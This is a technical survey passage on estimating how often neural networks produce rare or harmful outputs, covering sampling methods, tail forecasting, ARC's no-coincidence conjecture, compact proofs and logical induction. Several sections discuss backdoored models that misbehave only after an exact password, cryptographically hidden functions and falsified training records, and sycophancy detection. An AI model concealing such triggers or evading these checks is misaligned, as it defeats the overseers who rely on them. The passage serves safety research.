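- **Quadratic logit decomposition** records the final activations on random inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real examples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target.
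- **Gaussian logit difference** fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and uses it to estimate how often the gap closes.

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ by the loss $p/q - \ln(p/q) - 1$, which is zero for a perfect estimate. The averages over the eight distributions were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
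| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian logit difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Independent token gradient | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best at every model size, but even its estimates were rough. A loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate that is 3.8 times too low or 11 times too high.

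The scores also somewhat overstate the methods' accuracy, because Wu and Hilton rescaled each method's estimates using the true probabilities of other tokens. They did this partly because the loss is infinite for an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those true probabilities in practice. They found that without the rescaling, importance sampling often gave exactly zero for the rarest tokens, while quadratic logit decomposition gave estimates that were too high.

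A third approach searches the space of activations in stages. It was generally more accurate than quadratic logit decomposition when errors in both directions counted equally, but less accurate when underestimates counted much more than overestimates. Some of the activations it finds may also not correspond to any possible text. Comparisons for the rarest outputs are uncertain too, because a frequency of $10^{-9}$ in 4.3 billion runs means only about four occurrences.

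Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find an input that produces the rare output. For a hash function like SHA-256, nobody knows how to find an input that gives a chosen output, but presuming independence still gives a sensible probability. They also want to train models to lower the estimated probability of bad behaviour. With importance sampling, this amounts to training on bad examples already found, which developers already do.

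### Rare replies to a single prompt

A chat model can give rare replies even to a fixed prompt, because its decoder picks tokens at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the highest-scoring token, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it wrote 10,000 random replies to each.

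To estimate these probabilities from fewer replies, the researchers created an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed vector to its activations. They sampled replies from that version and weighted each by its probability under the original model relative to the unsafe one. This took 10 to 20 times fewer replies than plain sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the weights.

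Small changes in a prompt's wording had a large effect on the estimated probability of a harmful reply. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate was about one in a million, but the worst of 25 rewordings raised it to 19%. A low estimate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence that similar prompts are also unlikely to produce a harmful reply.

Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 plain replies per request, too few to confirm probabilities far below 1 in 10,000. Some of their estimates are much lower, including one of $5 \times 10^{-12}$. Mistakes by the language model that judges the replies also limit how low an estimate can go. If it wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless replies, the estimate will stay near that level even if real harm is much rarer.

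### Extrapolating from the largest values

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) first find the probability that each prompt produces a particular harmful output. For a specific sentence, they can calculate this from the model's token probabilities, even if the model never produces the sentence when sampled. They then use the highest probabilities in a small set of prompts to forecast the highest in a much larger set.

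Let $Q(n)$ be the level that 1 prompt in $n$ exceeds. The method assumes that, for large $n$, the score $-\ln(-\ln Q(n))$ increases linearly with $\ln n$. This is one of the three standard patterns that extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores.

For example, suppose 1 prompt in 100 exceeds a probability of $10^{-6}$, and 1 in 1,000 exceeds $10^{-4}$. The magnitude of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, 1 prompt in 10,000 will exceed $10^{-2.67}$, or about 0.2%, and 1 in 100,000 will exceed $10^{-1.78}$, or about 1.7%.

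A test of this method on Anthropic models used prompts that asked about 19 dangerous substances. It used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of 10 of the truth in 72% of cases. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off.

For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the prompts, which gave an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. The gap was wider when they forecast how often a prompt would exceed a high threshold, with an average error of 0.8 powers of ten using the ten highest scores and 3.7 using the bell curve. Raising the number of prompts from 100 to 1,000 slightly reduced the first method's error but increased the bell curve's from 3.3 to 4.0. The extra prompts were mostly ordinary and didn't help the bell curve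 describe the extremes.

Because the forecast relies on only ten values, it can change a lot depending on which prompts are in the small set. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for deployments at most a thousand times larger than the evaluation, and drew both sets of prompts from the same distribution. The distributions would differ if attackers changed their prompts in response to the model.

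### Calculating a rare probability from the weights

Cumulant propagation never runs the network, so it doesn't need any examples of the rare output. Wu and colleagues tested it on rare outputs by replacing the last ReLU in random networks with a function that returns 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then a probability. The networks had a width of 256 and four hidden layers, counting the one with the new function.

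Tracking cumulants up to order 3 took about as much arithmetic as $N = 5{,}695$ runs. For probabilities 100 times lower than $1/N$, or about 1 in 570,000, the relative error was under 30%. The method beat sampling and three other baselines until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than $1/N$. Plain sampling does worse than a guess of zero once the probability is below $1/N$, because even one occurrence in the sample makes the estimate far too high.

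Success on random networks doesn't guarantee success on others. In a wide random network, each hidden sum adds up hundreds of weakly related terms, which makes it nearly Gaussian. The small network's output combines only two, and the error from treating $y$ as Gaussian grows quickly with the threshold:

| Threshold for $y$ | True probability | Gaussian estimate | Estimate is too low by a factor of |
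|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.039 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.0022 | 0.00021 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 390 |
| 4 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 70,000 |

The estimate at threshold 4 is too low because the two hidden units partly cancel when both are active, which keeps the variance small, but $y$ exceeds 4 mainly when the second unit is inactive or nearly so, and then almost nothing cancels. Accounting for the inputs that give exactly 0 almost removed the error at threshold 1, but it still leaves the estimate at threshold 4 about 14 times too low.

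### When the tail differs from the bulk

Ordinary cases determine the predictions of the Gaussian logit difference, quadratic logit decomposition and the bell curve, so all three assume that the tail (the rare extreme cases) resembles ordinary cases. Multiplying the failure rates of three safeguards also assumes that the safeguards are as unrelated in a disaster as they appear at other times. Jones and colleagues make the weaker assumption that the most extreme prompts continue the trend of the ten highest observed. Cumulant propagation uses no observed cases, but it can fail in a similar way if the cumulants it ignores matter mainly in the tail.

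Importance sampling and methods that work in stages sample the rare cases directly, so they don't rely on the tail resembling the bulk of the distribution. Their accuracy depends on the search reaching every region that contributes much to the probability.

We can often detect a difference between tail and bulk by checking an estimate on moderately rare outputs. In 10,000 runs of the small network, $y$ exceeds 2 about 22 times, while the Gaussian estimate predicts 2 times. This mismatch is a reason to distrust the Gaussian estimate of the probability that $y$ exceeds 4. For a language model, we can forecast the extremes of a large set of prompts from a small part of it and see whether the errors grow with the size of the large set.

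Activations can also show a heavier tail directly. When Parulekar and Liu fitted distributions to their models' activations, Gaussian fits typically had about five times the loss of fits that allowed more extreme values. Wu and Hilton found that quadratic logit decomposition stopped improving with more runs while still worse than importance sampling. They concluded that the two parts it treats as independent are related.

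A single occurrence can be enough to reject an estimate. If $y$ exceeded 4 only as often as the Gaussian estimate implies, the chance of seeing it once in 10 million random runs would be about 1 in 100,000. Inputs found by deliberate search can't be counted this way, but their total probability under the original distribution is a lower bound on the probability of the output. If that total is higher than the estimate, the estimate is too low.

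None of these checks can rule out a difference that appears only in cases rarer than any that anyone has reached. For example, a model might misbehave only after an exact password.

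## Accounting for structure that training put into the weights

The presumption of independence is often reasonable for random weights but less so for trained ones, because training keeps the changes that make a network's parts work well together. For example, training produces units that copy or cancel one another. It could also produce a network that misbehaves after one exact password, which random weights are very unlikely to do.

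### Why independence is the wrong default

Suppose a developer keeps the small network's first hidden unit and output weights, but wants $y$ to exceed 1 as rarely as possible. The developer draws 1,000 candidates for the second unit, each with two random input weights whose squares add up to 1, and keeps the best one. Its weights typically point within a fifth of a degree of the first unit's. The second unit then almost copies the first, so the subtraction cancels nearly everything and $y$ practically never exceeds 1.

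If we assume the two units are independent, we get a probability of 11.3% for every candidate, including this one. That was an acceptable guess before the selection, because the average over all candidates is about 9%. Training selects much more strongly than picking the best of 1,000 does.

Tracking covariances would correct this estimate, but training can also create relations that covariances miss. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a network computes

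$$x_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \text{ReLU}(-x_1 - x_2) - 1.$$

Suppose a network multiplies two independent inputs, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. The product is 1 if the inputs agree and −1 if they differ. Any two of these three numbers are independent, so all the covariances are zero. Someone who knew only the means and covariances would naturally guess that all three numbers equal 1 with probability 1/8, but the true probability is 1/4. The relation among the three first appears in their third-order cumulant. If the network multiplied ten such inputs, the relation would first appear at order 11, far beyond what anyone can track in a wide network.

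### The no-coincidence principle

Nobody can check a large network for every possible relation. A more modest hope is that whenever a default estimate is wildly wrong, there is a reason that someone could find and add to the calculation.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed a general principle of this kind. He asked why mathematicians believe some statements that nobody has proved, such as that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the first million digits, its count would be 33 standard deviations above the expected number. Gowers proposed that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason, which he called the no-coincidence principle. Nobody can see a reason for 3 to appear more often than other digits in π, so mathematicians expect that it doesn't. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence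 principle* (2025) applies Gowers's principle to computations.

The reason need not be a proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians have a convincing explanation for this, but their proof depends on conjectures stronger than the Riemann hypothesis.

A trained network's average error on the training data is far lower than a random network's, which is also an apparent coincidence. ARC assumes in its research that something in the weights explains this. ARC writes that it might change its research direction if the principle turned out to be false for computations.

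### A conjecture about circuits

ARC makes the principle precise using reversible circuits, in which every gate can be undone, so different inputs always give different outputs. The circuit maps $3n$ bits to $3n$ bits. The supposed coincidence is that no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros.

For $n = 20$, about 1.1 trillion inputs end in 20 zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs like a random shuffle, each of these has about a one-in-a-million chance of giving an output that ends in 20 zeros, so we expect about a million such outputs. The probability of none at all is

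$$\left(1 - 2^{-n}\right)^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n},$$

which is about $10^{-455{,}000}$.

Some circuits do have this property. One that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones, for example. The conjecture is that a single polynomial-time program, the verifier, can recognise such structure when someone points it out in a string of advice:

- For every circuit with the property, some advice of polynomial length makes the verifier accept.
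- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes it accept.

If the second condition covered every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, and every true guarantee about a circuit or network would have a short proof. ARC, like most complexity theorists, doesn't believe this. The 99% version allows the verifier to accept circuits that only might have the property. For example, a circuit that leaves its first $n$ bits alone and scrambles the rest has about a 37% chance of having the property. The verifier can accept all such circuits without checking which ones have it, because they are a tiny share of all circuits.

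ARC's first attempt at a conjecture was about ordinary circuits that output 1 for every input. It was too easy, because a verifier could ignore the advice and run the circuit on a few random inputs. Many natural kinds of random circuit also give the same output for almost every input, so the property was not surprising.

### Random neural networks instead of circuits

In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) look for a version of the conjecture about neural networks. They need random networks whose outputs for different inputs are nearly independent, because otherwise a striking pattern in the outputs might not be a coincidence.

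Dunbar and Aaronson prove that, for very wide networks with suitably scaled random weights, the outputs for different inputs become nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and has an average output of zero for a standard Gaussian input. Tanh meets this condition, but ReLU doesn't, because its average is 0.399. If a hidden sum in a ReLU network has a correlation of 0.6 between two inputs across random draws of the weights, the correlation rises to 0.68 in the next layer and approaches 1 as the network gets deeper. Subtracting 0.399 from each ReLU's output makes the correlation fall from 0.6 to 0.53 in one layer and then shrink towards 0.

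The proposed coincidence is that, in a random tanh network with $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs, no input made up of 1s and −1s makes every output negative. As stated, this is not rare enough. There are $2^n$ such inputs, and each makes all $n$ outputs negative with probability $2^{-n}$, so we expect one of them to do so. If the outputs for different inputs were independent, about 37% of random networks would have the property by chance, and the verifier would have to accept them all. The property would be extremely rare if it instead required that no such input make at least half of the outputs negative.

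Another limitation is that networks may need to be exponentially wide for their outputs to be as close to independent as those of random reversible circuits. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true. They argue that proving the original conjecture would be evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure, and that refuting it would suggest that inscrutable circuits can be common, including inside AI models.

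### Reasons for doubt

One objection is that some coincidences will happen by luck if there are enough opportunities. ARC replies, in the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, that we should count the opportunities. Ten bits can specify any of 1,024 possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten should be true for no particular reason.

The circuit property is rare enough to pass this test when $n$ is large. For $n = 20$, a circuit of the size ARC suggests takes fewer than 250,000 bits to describe, so there are fewer than $2^{250{,}000}$ such circuits. Each has the property by chance with a probability of about $2^{-1{,}500{,}000}$, so we should expect none to have it by chance. For $n = 10$, the same calculation gives a great many circuits that have the property by chance, so the argument works only for large circuits. ARC's experiments were on small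 circuits, and those with the property had obvious structure. ARC accepts that these experiments leave open what happens in large circuits.

A more serious objection comes from Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, that the quickest way to find out what a simple system does is often to run it. A commenter argues that most mathematical truths are like this, and that mathematicians usually find reasons for the truths they study because they choose unusually orderly questions. The commenter also cites Gödel's speed-up theorem, according to which some true statements have only astronomically long proofs.

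ARC answers that the advice doesn't have to be a proof. But the commenter expects any fixed system of heuristic arguments to have blind spots too. This worry is hard to dismiss because the conjecture requires one verifier for all circuits, so an infinite series of circuits with structure that no verifier could recognise would refute it. Presenting such a series would be difficult because, as another commenter notes, a proof that every circuit in the series has the property could itself serve as advice. A refutation would therefore have to show that the circuits exist without identifying them.

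ARC says that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false, and ARC itself expects that it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that, with a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. Anyone who accepts the assumption but doesn't believe one of the stronger versions must therefore reject the original.

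Even if the conjecture is true, the explanations may not be very useful. The conjecture implies that advice exists, but not that anyone can find it. An explanation of a language model might also consist largely of memorised facts, such as that "Obama" usually follows "Barack". ARC expects its explanations to include many such regularities.

### Counting surprise in bits

ARC uses surprise accounting to judge whether an explanation accounts for everything a network does. An event with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit and ten heads in a row carry ten. The total surprise is the surprise of the facts that the explanation relies on plus whatever surprise remains once we accept the explanation.

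Suppose training has made the small network's second hidden unit an exact copy of the first, and $y$ does not exceed 1 on any of 1,000 test inputs. Presuming independence, we would expect each input to give a $y$ above 1 with probability 0.113. The surprise is then

$$1{,}000 \times \log_2\frac{1}{0.887} \approx 173 \text{ bits}.$$

A better explanation is that the two units have the same input weights. If each weight is stored in 8 bits, two random weights would match the first unit's with probability $2^{-16}$, so this fact carries 16 bits of surprise. Once we know it, we can deduce that $y$ is always 0, so the output adds no further surprise.

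| Explanation | Surprise in the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 173 bits | 173 bits |
| Calculate all 1,000 outputs one by one | 173 bits | 0 bits | 173 bits |
| The second unit copies the first | 16 bits | 0 bits | 16 bits |

Calculating every output removes all doubt about the results but doesn't lower the total surprise, because each result adds a small surprise. In *AlgZoo*, Hilton (2026) counts a model as fully understood when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. Training had to pick one of 65,536 combinations of two weights, which is 16 bits of optimisation, so the third explanation meets this standard.

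The totals depend on the starting probabilities. Someone who thought every rate of $y$ above 1, from 0% to 100%, was equally likely would assign a probability of 1 in 1,001 to getting 1,000 results with no $y$ above 1. Those results would then carry only 10 bits of surprise, fewer than the explanation requires. But this starting point treats the inputs already tested as evidence about the others, which ARC's rule for mechanistic estimates forbids, so the rule affects how much there is to explain.

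### Networks with fewer than 1,500 weights

AlgZoo is a collection of small trained models, with 8 to 1,408 parameters each, that ARC released in January 2026 to test methods of explanation. Hilton reports that the largest model ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next largest model it studied in depth has 432, and ARC has failed to fully understand it.

Both models read a sequence of numbers and report the position of the second largest. An even simpler model, with 10 parameters, does this for sequences of two numbers and is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. ARC explained this model by dividing the inputs into regions where the network is linear and checking each region, for a total surprise of about 40 bits. This method soon becomes impractical for deeper networks.

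The 32-parameter model handles three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries in the model's weights to reduce the number of checks, and estimating its accuracy this way was roughly as efficient as sampling. The researchers also understood the model well enough to build one by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

The 432-parameter model has 16 hidden units, handles ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what several of its units do. For example, one tracks the largest number so far, and others compute the largest number with one entry left out. ARC used this idea to build a 22-unit network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but could not use what it knew about the trained network to estimate that network's accuracy well. The matching sampling principle predicts that it is possible to do as well as sampling on this model, and Hilton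 writes that doing so would be a major breakthrough.

Knowing what some units do is not enough to estimate how often a network is right, because the unexplained units also affect the output and the estimate has to account for them.

### Proofs of accuracy from knowledge of the mechanism

A proof can deal with the unexplained parts of a network by assuming they do as much harm as possible. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* to prove lower bounds on accuracy. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which algorithm a network has learned from its internals.

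They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. A transformer's attention mechanism sets how much each part of the input contributes to the output. In these models, increasing a number by 1 multiplies its share of attention by about 3.4 relative to the others, so the largest number gets most of the attention and the model copies it to the output.

Running a model on all 16.8 million inputs gives its exact accuracy, which averages 99.92%, but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. Another proof shows that a model is right on a sequence if it is right on certain simplified versions of that sequence, which have at most three distinct numbers. This proof takes about 34 million operations and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. Proofs that use more of the model's mechanism need only about 2 million operations, but the best of them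 guarantees just 70%.

Part of the loss comes from bounding each component separately. If two components depend on the same number, a crude proof may assume that it has a different value in each, which is impossible. Without a trick that reduces this problem, the 70% guarantee falls to 35%.

Gross and colleagues identify the accumulation of small, unstructured errors as a central obstacle. If 100 errors of 0.01 have unrelated signs, they typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof that uses no information about the signs has to allow for a total of 1. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic estimates based on the presumption that the errors are unrelated. These estimates would not be guarantees, and that presumption would have to hold after training.

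Later work applied compact proofs to networks with ReLU layers. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. They found that its 512 ReLU units approximate an integral, much as a row of thin rectangles approximates the area under a curve. They could then bound the error of this approximation for all inputs in time proportional to the number of parameters. The upper bounds they proved on the relative error ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, while the true relative error was between 0.03 and 0.05.

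Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. A proof based on their explanation of how the networks work guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, but gave only the useless bound of 0% for about half. They found that many of the networks in that half did not work as the explanation described. An earlier explanation of the same kind of network gave a bound of 0% in every case, although experiments that altered the networks' internals had seemed to support it.

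| Proof | What it guarantees | True value | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues, simplified sequences | Accuracy of at least 95.3% on average | 99.92% | 1/4,000,000 of checking every input |
| Gross and colleagues, best of the shortest proofs | Accuracy of at least 70.2% on average | 99.92% | 1/67,000,000 of checking every input |
| Yip and colleagues | Relative error of at most 0.48 to 0.70 | 0.03 to 0.05 | Proportional to the number of parameters |
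| Wu, Jaburi and colleagues | Accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks | About 100% | 1/3 of the time for checking every input |

A correct explanation can still yield a bound of 0% if it is incomplete or if the proof assumed the worst case where it didn't need to. A tight bound is much stronger evidence for an explanation than a bound of 0% is against it, because a valid proof can't overstate a network's accuracy, even if the explanation behind it is false.

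All these proofs concern tiny networks with precisely defined tasks. Researchers have so far written them by hand, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies the difficulty of doing so as the main bottleneck for larger models. As a partial remedy, it explores deriving the proof from a second, simpler model trained on the first one's activations. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove less ambitious claims, showing that a finding about a transformer's attention on one input also holds for all inputs within a stated distance of it. Their proofs don't cover inputs further away.

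### A language model that reads weights

On November 2, 2026, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT published *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, which studies whether a language model can explain a network by reading its weights. In one experiment, they trained four networks to play simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway on a 10-by-10 grid. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each network's weights as a long list of numbers and asked which game the network played. The model had to answer in a single response, without running code (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*). It named the right game all four times.

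Luck is unlikely to explain this, because even random guessing among the four games would get all four right only once in 256 attempts. The critics instead argue that the task was easy. Goedecke (2026) points out in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that each input corresponds to one square of the grid and belongs to a labelled channel, such as "agent" or "moving objects". The first layer, which connects directly to these inputs, contains 16,000 of the roughly 17,000 weights. Three lines of code can calculate how strongly the network responds to each square. For Breakout, the "agent" weights are large along the bottom row, where the paddle moves.

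Other models' results support this criticism. Willison gave the same prompts to Qwen 3.8 27B, a much smaller model running on a laptop, and it correctly named Breakout, Pong and Pac-Man after 46 to 65 minutes each. It was still working on Freeway when he published. Finding the pattern in a list of thousands of numbers is still impressive, but naming the games would be much harder if the researchers removed the labels and shuffled the order of the squares.

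The study's other weight-reading tests were also small. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reports that Astra named the shape that each of three image-generating networks had learned to draw, but the networks' output weights already looked much like pictures of the shapes. Astra also named the training language of three small text models in six out of six attempts. When asked to tell from the weights alone which of two models was sycophantic, it failed all four times. It succeeded all three times once it could see the models' attention patterns on texts of its choice, but guessing would do that well one time in eight.

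In the study's most striking result, Astra changed 0.016% of the weights of a small language model that often got stuck in loops, which raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Besides reading the weights, Astra used code and 50 forward passes, and Goedecke argues that a competent human researcher would have taken the same steps.

Naming the game a network plays isn't enough to estimate how often it will make a bad move. We would also need to know how well the weights carry out the strategy and on which positions they fail. A language model might still be useful for proposing explanations, which we could then test with a surprise count or a compact proof.

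### Functions hidden from anyone who sees only the weights

Every method in this section so far works from the finished weights, but cryptographic results show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a network can contain a function that nobody can feasibly discover from those weights alone. Dunbar and Aaronson note that, in the worst case, someone can obfuscate a model cryptographically.

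This doesn't contradict the no-coincidence principle, which is only the claim that an explanation exists. The person who hid the function has a short explanation of what the network does, but someone who receives only the weights may have no practical way to find it. The results also don't show that ordinary training hides functions in this way.

One reason to record the training process is that the record may contain information that is infeasible to recover afterwards. ARC proposes monitoring training to detect structure as it enters the weights, then turning that structure into advice for a mechanistic estimator. The estimator would then estimate quantities such as the probability of a catastrophic failure.

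A full record of training would include the weights at every step, which take up 2 terabytes per step for a model with a trillion weights stored at two bytes each. Developers could save only the data, its order and the random seeds, but anyone who wanted to inspect a step would then have to repeat the training up to that point with exactly the same arithmetic. The record also has to be accurate, and a developer who hid a function on purpose could falsify it.

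## Judging whether the probabilities are good

If a network outputs yes, someone who gave yes a 20% probability may still have reasoned well, and someone who gave it 100% may have guessed. To tell them apart, we need a standard that a person with limited computing power can meet. We can ask whether anyone with a stated amount of computing power could show that the probabilities are wrong. This is a more useful test than coherence, which only someone who has finished every calculation can achieve.

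### A market in uncomputed facts

Garrabrant and colleagues' logical induction weakens the Dutch book argument so that it applies to people who can't calculate everything. They imagine a market that opens once a day. A slow prover publishes a growing list of theorems. By day $n$, for example, the list might contain everything that Peano arithmetic can prove in at most $n$ characters. A price-setter posts a price for every sentence of the language, and a ticket on a sentence pays a dollar if the sentence is true. The traders are programs whose orders may depend on all prices so far, including today's. A trader's running time on day $n$ can't exceed some fixed power of $n$.

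Many tickets won't pay out for a very long time, so we need a way to value them in the meantime. Call a world plausible on day $n$ if it assigns true or false to every sentence in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the theorems published so far true. Let $T_i$ be the tickets and cash that a trader gains or gives up on day $i$, and let $\mathbb{W}(\cdot)$ be the value of a set of holdings in world $\mathbb{W}$. The trader exploits the market if the set

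$$\Big\{\mathbb{W}\big(T_1 + \cdots + T_n\big) : n \geq 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ plausible on day } n\Big\}$$

has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, the trader risks a fixed sum and stands to gain without bound. The prices form a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits them.

For example, a trader that buys ten tickets on "the network outputs yes" at 20 cents and ten on its negation at 30 cents gains \$5 in every plausible world. If the prices never change, it can make the same trade every day.

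### How to set the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can set such prices. The program works out what the traders would do at each possible set of prices and picks prices at which they gain almost nothing. Suppose one trader buys $5(0.6 - p)$ tickets on a sentence at price $p$ and another buys $3(0.2 - p)$, where a negative number means a sale. Together they buy $3.6 - 8p$ tickets, which is zero when the price is 45 cents.

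This requires orders to change continuously with the prices. Otherwise a trader could buy below 50 cents and sell at 50 cents or more, and no price would stop it trading. With continuous orders, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist, even for many sentences at once. The program searches for prices close enough to these that the combined orders gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$ in any world. The total gain over all days is then less than a dollar.

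There are infinitely many polynomial-time traders, so the program adds them to the combination one at a time. It makes a copy of trader number $k$ for each whole-dollar budget $b$, scales down any order that could lose more than the budget, and multiplies the copy's orders by $2^{-k-b}$. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combination could too, but the prices are chosen so that the combination can't.

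A polynomial-time price-setter can lose to a polynomial-time trader on SAT. Logical induction avoids this by giving the price-setter far more time than any trader.

### Prices for a series of network questions

A trader can run an ordinary forward pass in polynomial time, so the interesting questions are those that need more computation. One example uses a network that receives its own output as its next input, where question $n$ is whether the output is positive after $2^n$ passes. The question is short to write down, but by day 50 answering it directly takes about $10^{15}$ passes.

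Suppose the outputs repeat every three passes, but nobody has proved it. The remainder when $2^n$ is divided by 3 alternates between 2 and 1, so the answer might be yes on even days and no on odd days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of question $n$ on day $n$ then approaches a dollar on even days and zero on odd days, however long the individual proofs are. If it didn't, a simple trader could follow the pattern, buy the underpriced tickets and profit when the prover confirmed them.

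If 20% of the answers are yes, with no pattern that a fast program can use, the price approaches 20 cents. "No pattern" means that no polynomial-time rule, even one that uses the market prices, can pick out an infinite subset of the questions with a different share of yes answers. This makes precise the idea that a probability should match the share of yes answers among similar questions.

Logical inductors are also calibrated in the long run. Among the questions they give a probability near 80%, if the share whose answer is yes converges, it converges to about 80%. The share may not converge, because answers can come in clusters. Suppose the next billion questions all depend on one distant digit of π. Someone who can't compute the digit should give each question 50%, but the answers will be all yes or all no, so the probabilities will look badly calibrated. Garrabrant and colleagues prove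 a stronger guarantee for questions spaced far enough apart that a fast program can learn each answer before the next probability is due.

The price of each sentence converges. If it kept swinging, as a probability can when someone conditions on one theorem after another, a trader could buy at the bottom of each swing and sell at the top. The final prices are coherent, so every theorem costs a dollar and every contradiction costs nothing. Prices also come to equal their own expected future values, much as a good heuristic estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors.

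If the chained network never gives a negative output but the axioms can't prove this, the price of "it never gives a negative output" stays below a dollar forever. The price of "it gives a negative output within $f(n)$ passes" still falls to zero for any computable function $f$, however fast $f$ grows.

Some compromise of this kind is unavoidable. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that if probabilities for arithmetic meet various natural requirements, no formula of arithmetic can define them. Under the most natural weakening of those requirements, a formula can define the probabilities, but no program can compute them.

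### What the criterion leaves open

All these results describe what happens eventually. The criterion doesn't constrain prices over any finite number of days, so it doesn't constrain today's answer to any given question. A price-setter could set a price of 99% for "the small network outputs no at (1.3, 0.2)" today, set sensible prices from tomorrow on, and still be a logical inductor, because traders can gain only a finite amount from one day's mistakes.

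The theory of logical induction also gives no general way to compute how long to wait. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function gives, for every provable sentence and every level below a dollar, a day after which the sentence's price stays above that level. If such a function existed, a program could decide whether any sentence is provable by searching at the same time for a proof and for a level that the price fails to exceed on some day after the one the function gives. The second search would succeed for every unprovable sentence, because the price of such a sentence settles below a dollar. No program can decide provability for every sentence, so no such function exists. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a particular task.

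Critics consider this worse than the usual gap between theory and practice. A slow polynomial-time algorithm is often a first step towards a fast one, but there is no similar reason to expect a practical method when no program can bound the convergence time. Defenders reply that the construction does limit the total number of mistakes, as many results in machine learning do.

We can work out that limit from the construction. The combined traders gain less than a dollar, and the other copies lose at most two dollars after weighting, so trader $k$ with budget $b$ gains less than $3 \times 2^{k+b}$ dollars. Trader 10, with a budget of one dollar, gains less than \$6,144. If it makes 10 cents each time it corrects a certain kind of mistake, the market can make that mistake at most 61,440 times. For trader 100, the limit is about $8 \times 10^{31}$. The mistakes can come at any time, so the limit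 doesn't help with today's question either.

Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are not meant for practical use. The program searches for prices by brute force and has no way to concentrate on the questions someone cares about. They suggest building a practical version from a small collection of fast traders in a limited field, but had not tested one. The same method can also price observations, such as the pixels of a webcam image, so one market could in principle cover both users' prompts and a model's replies.

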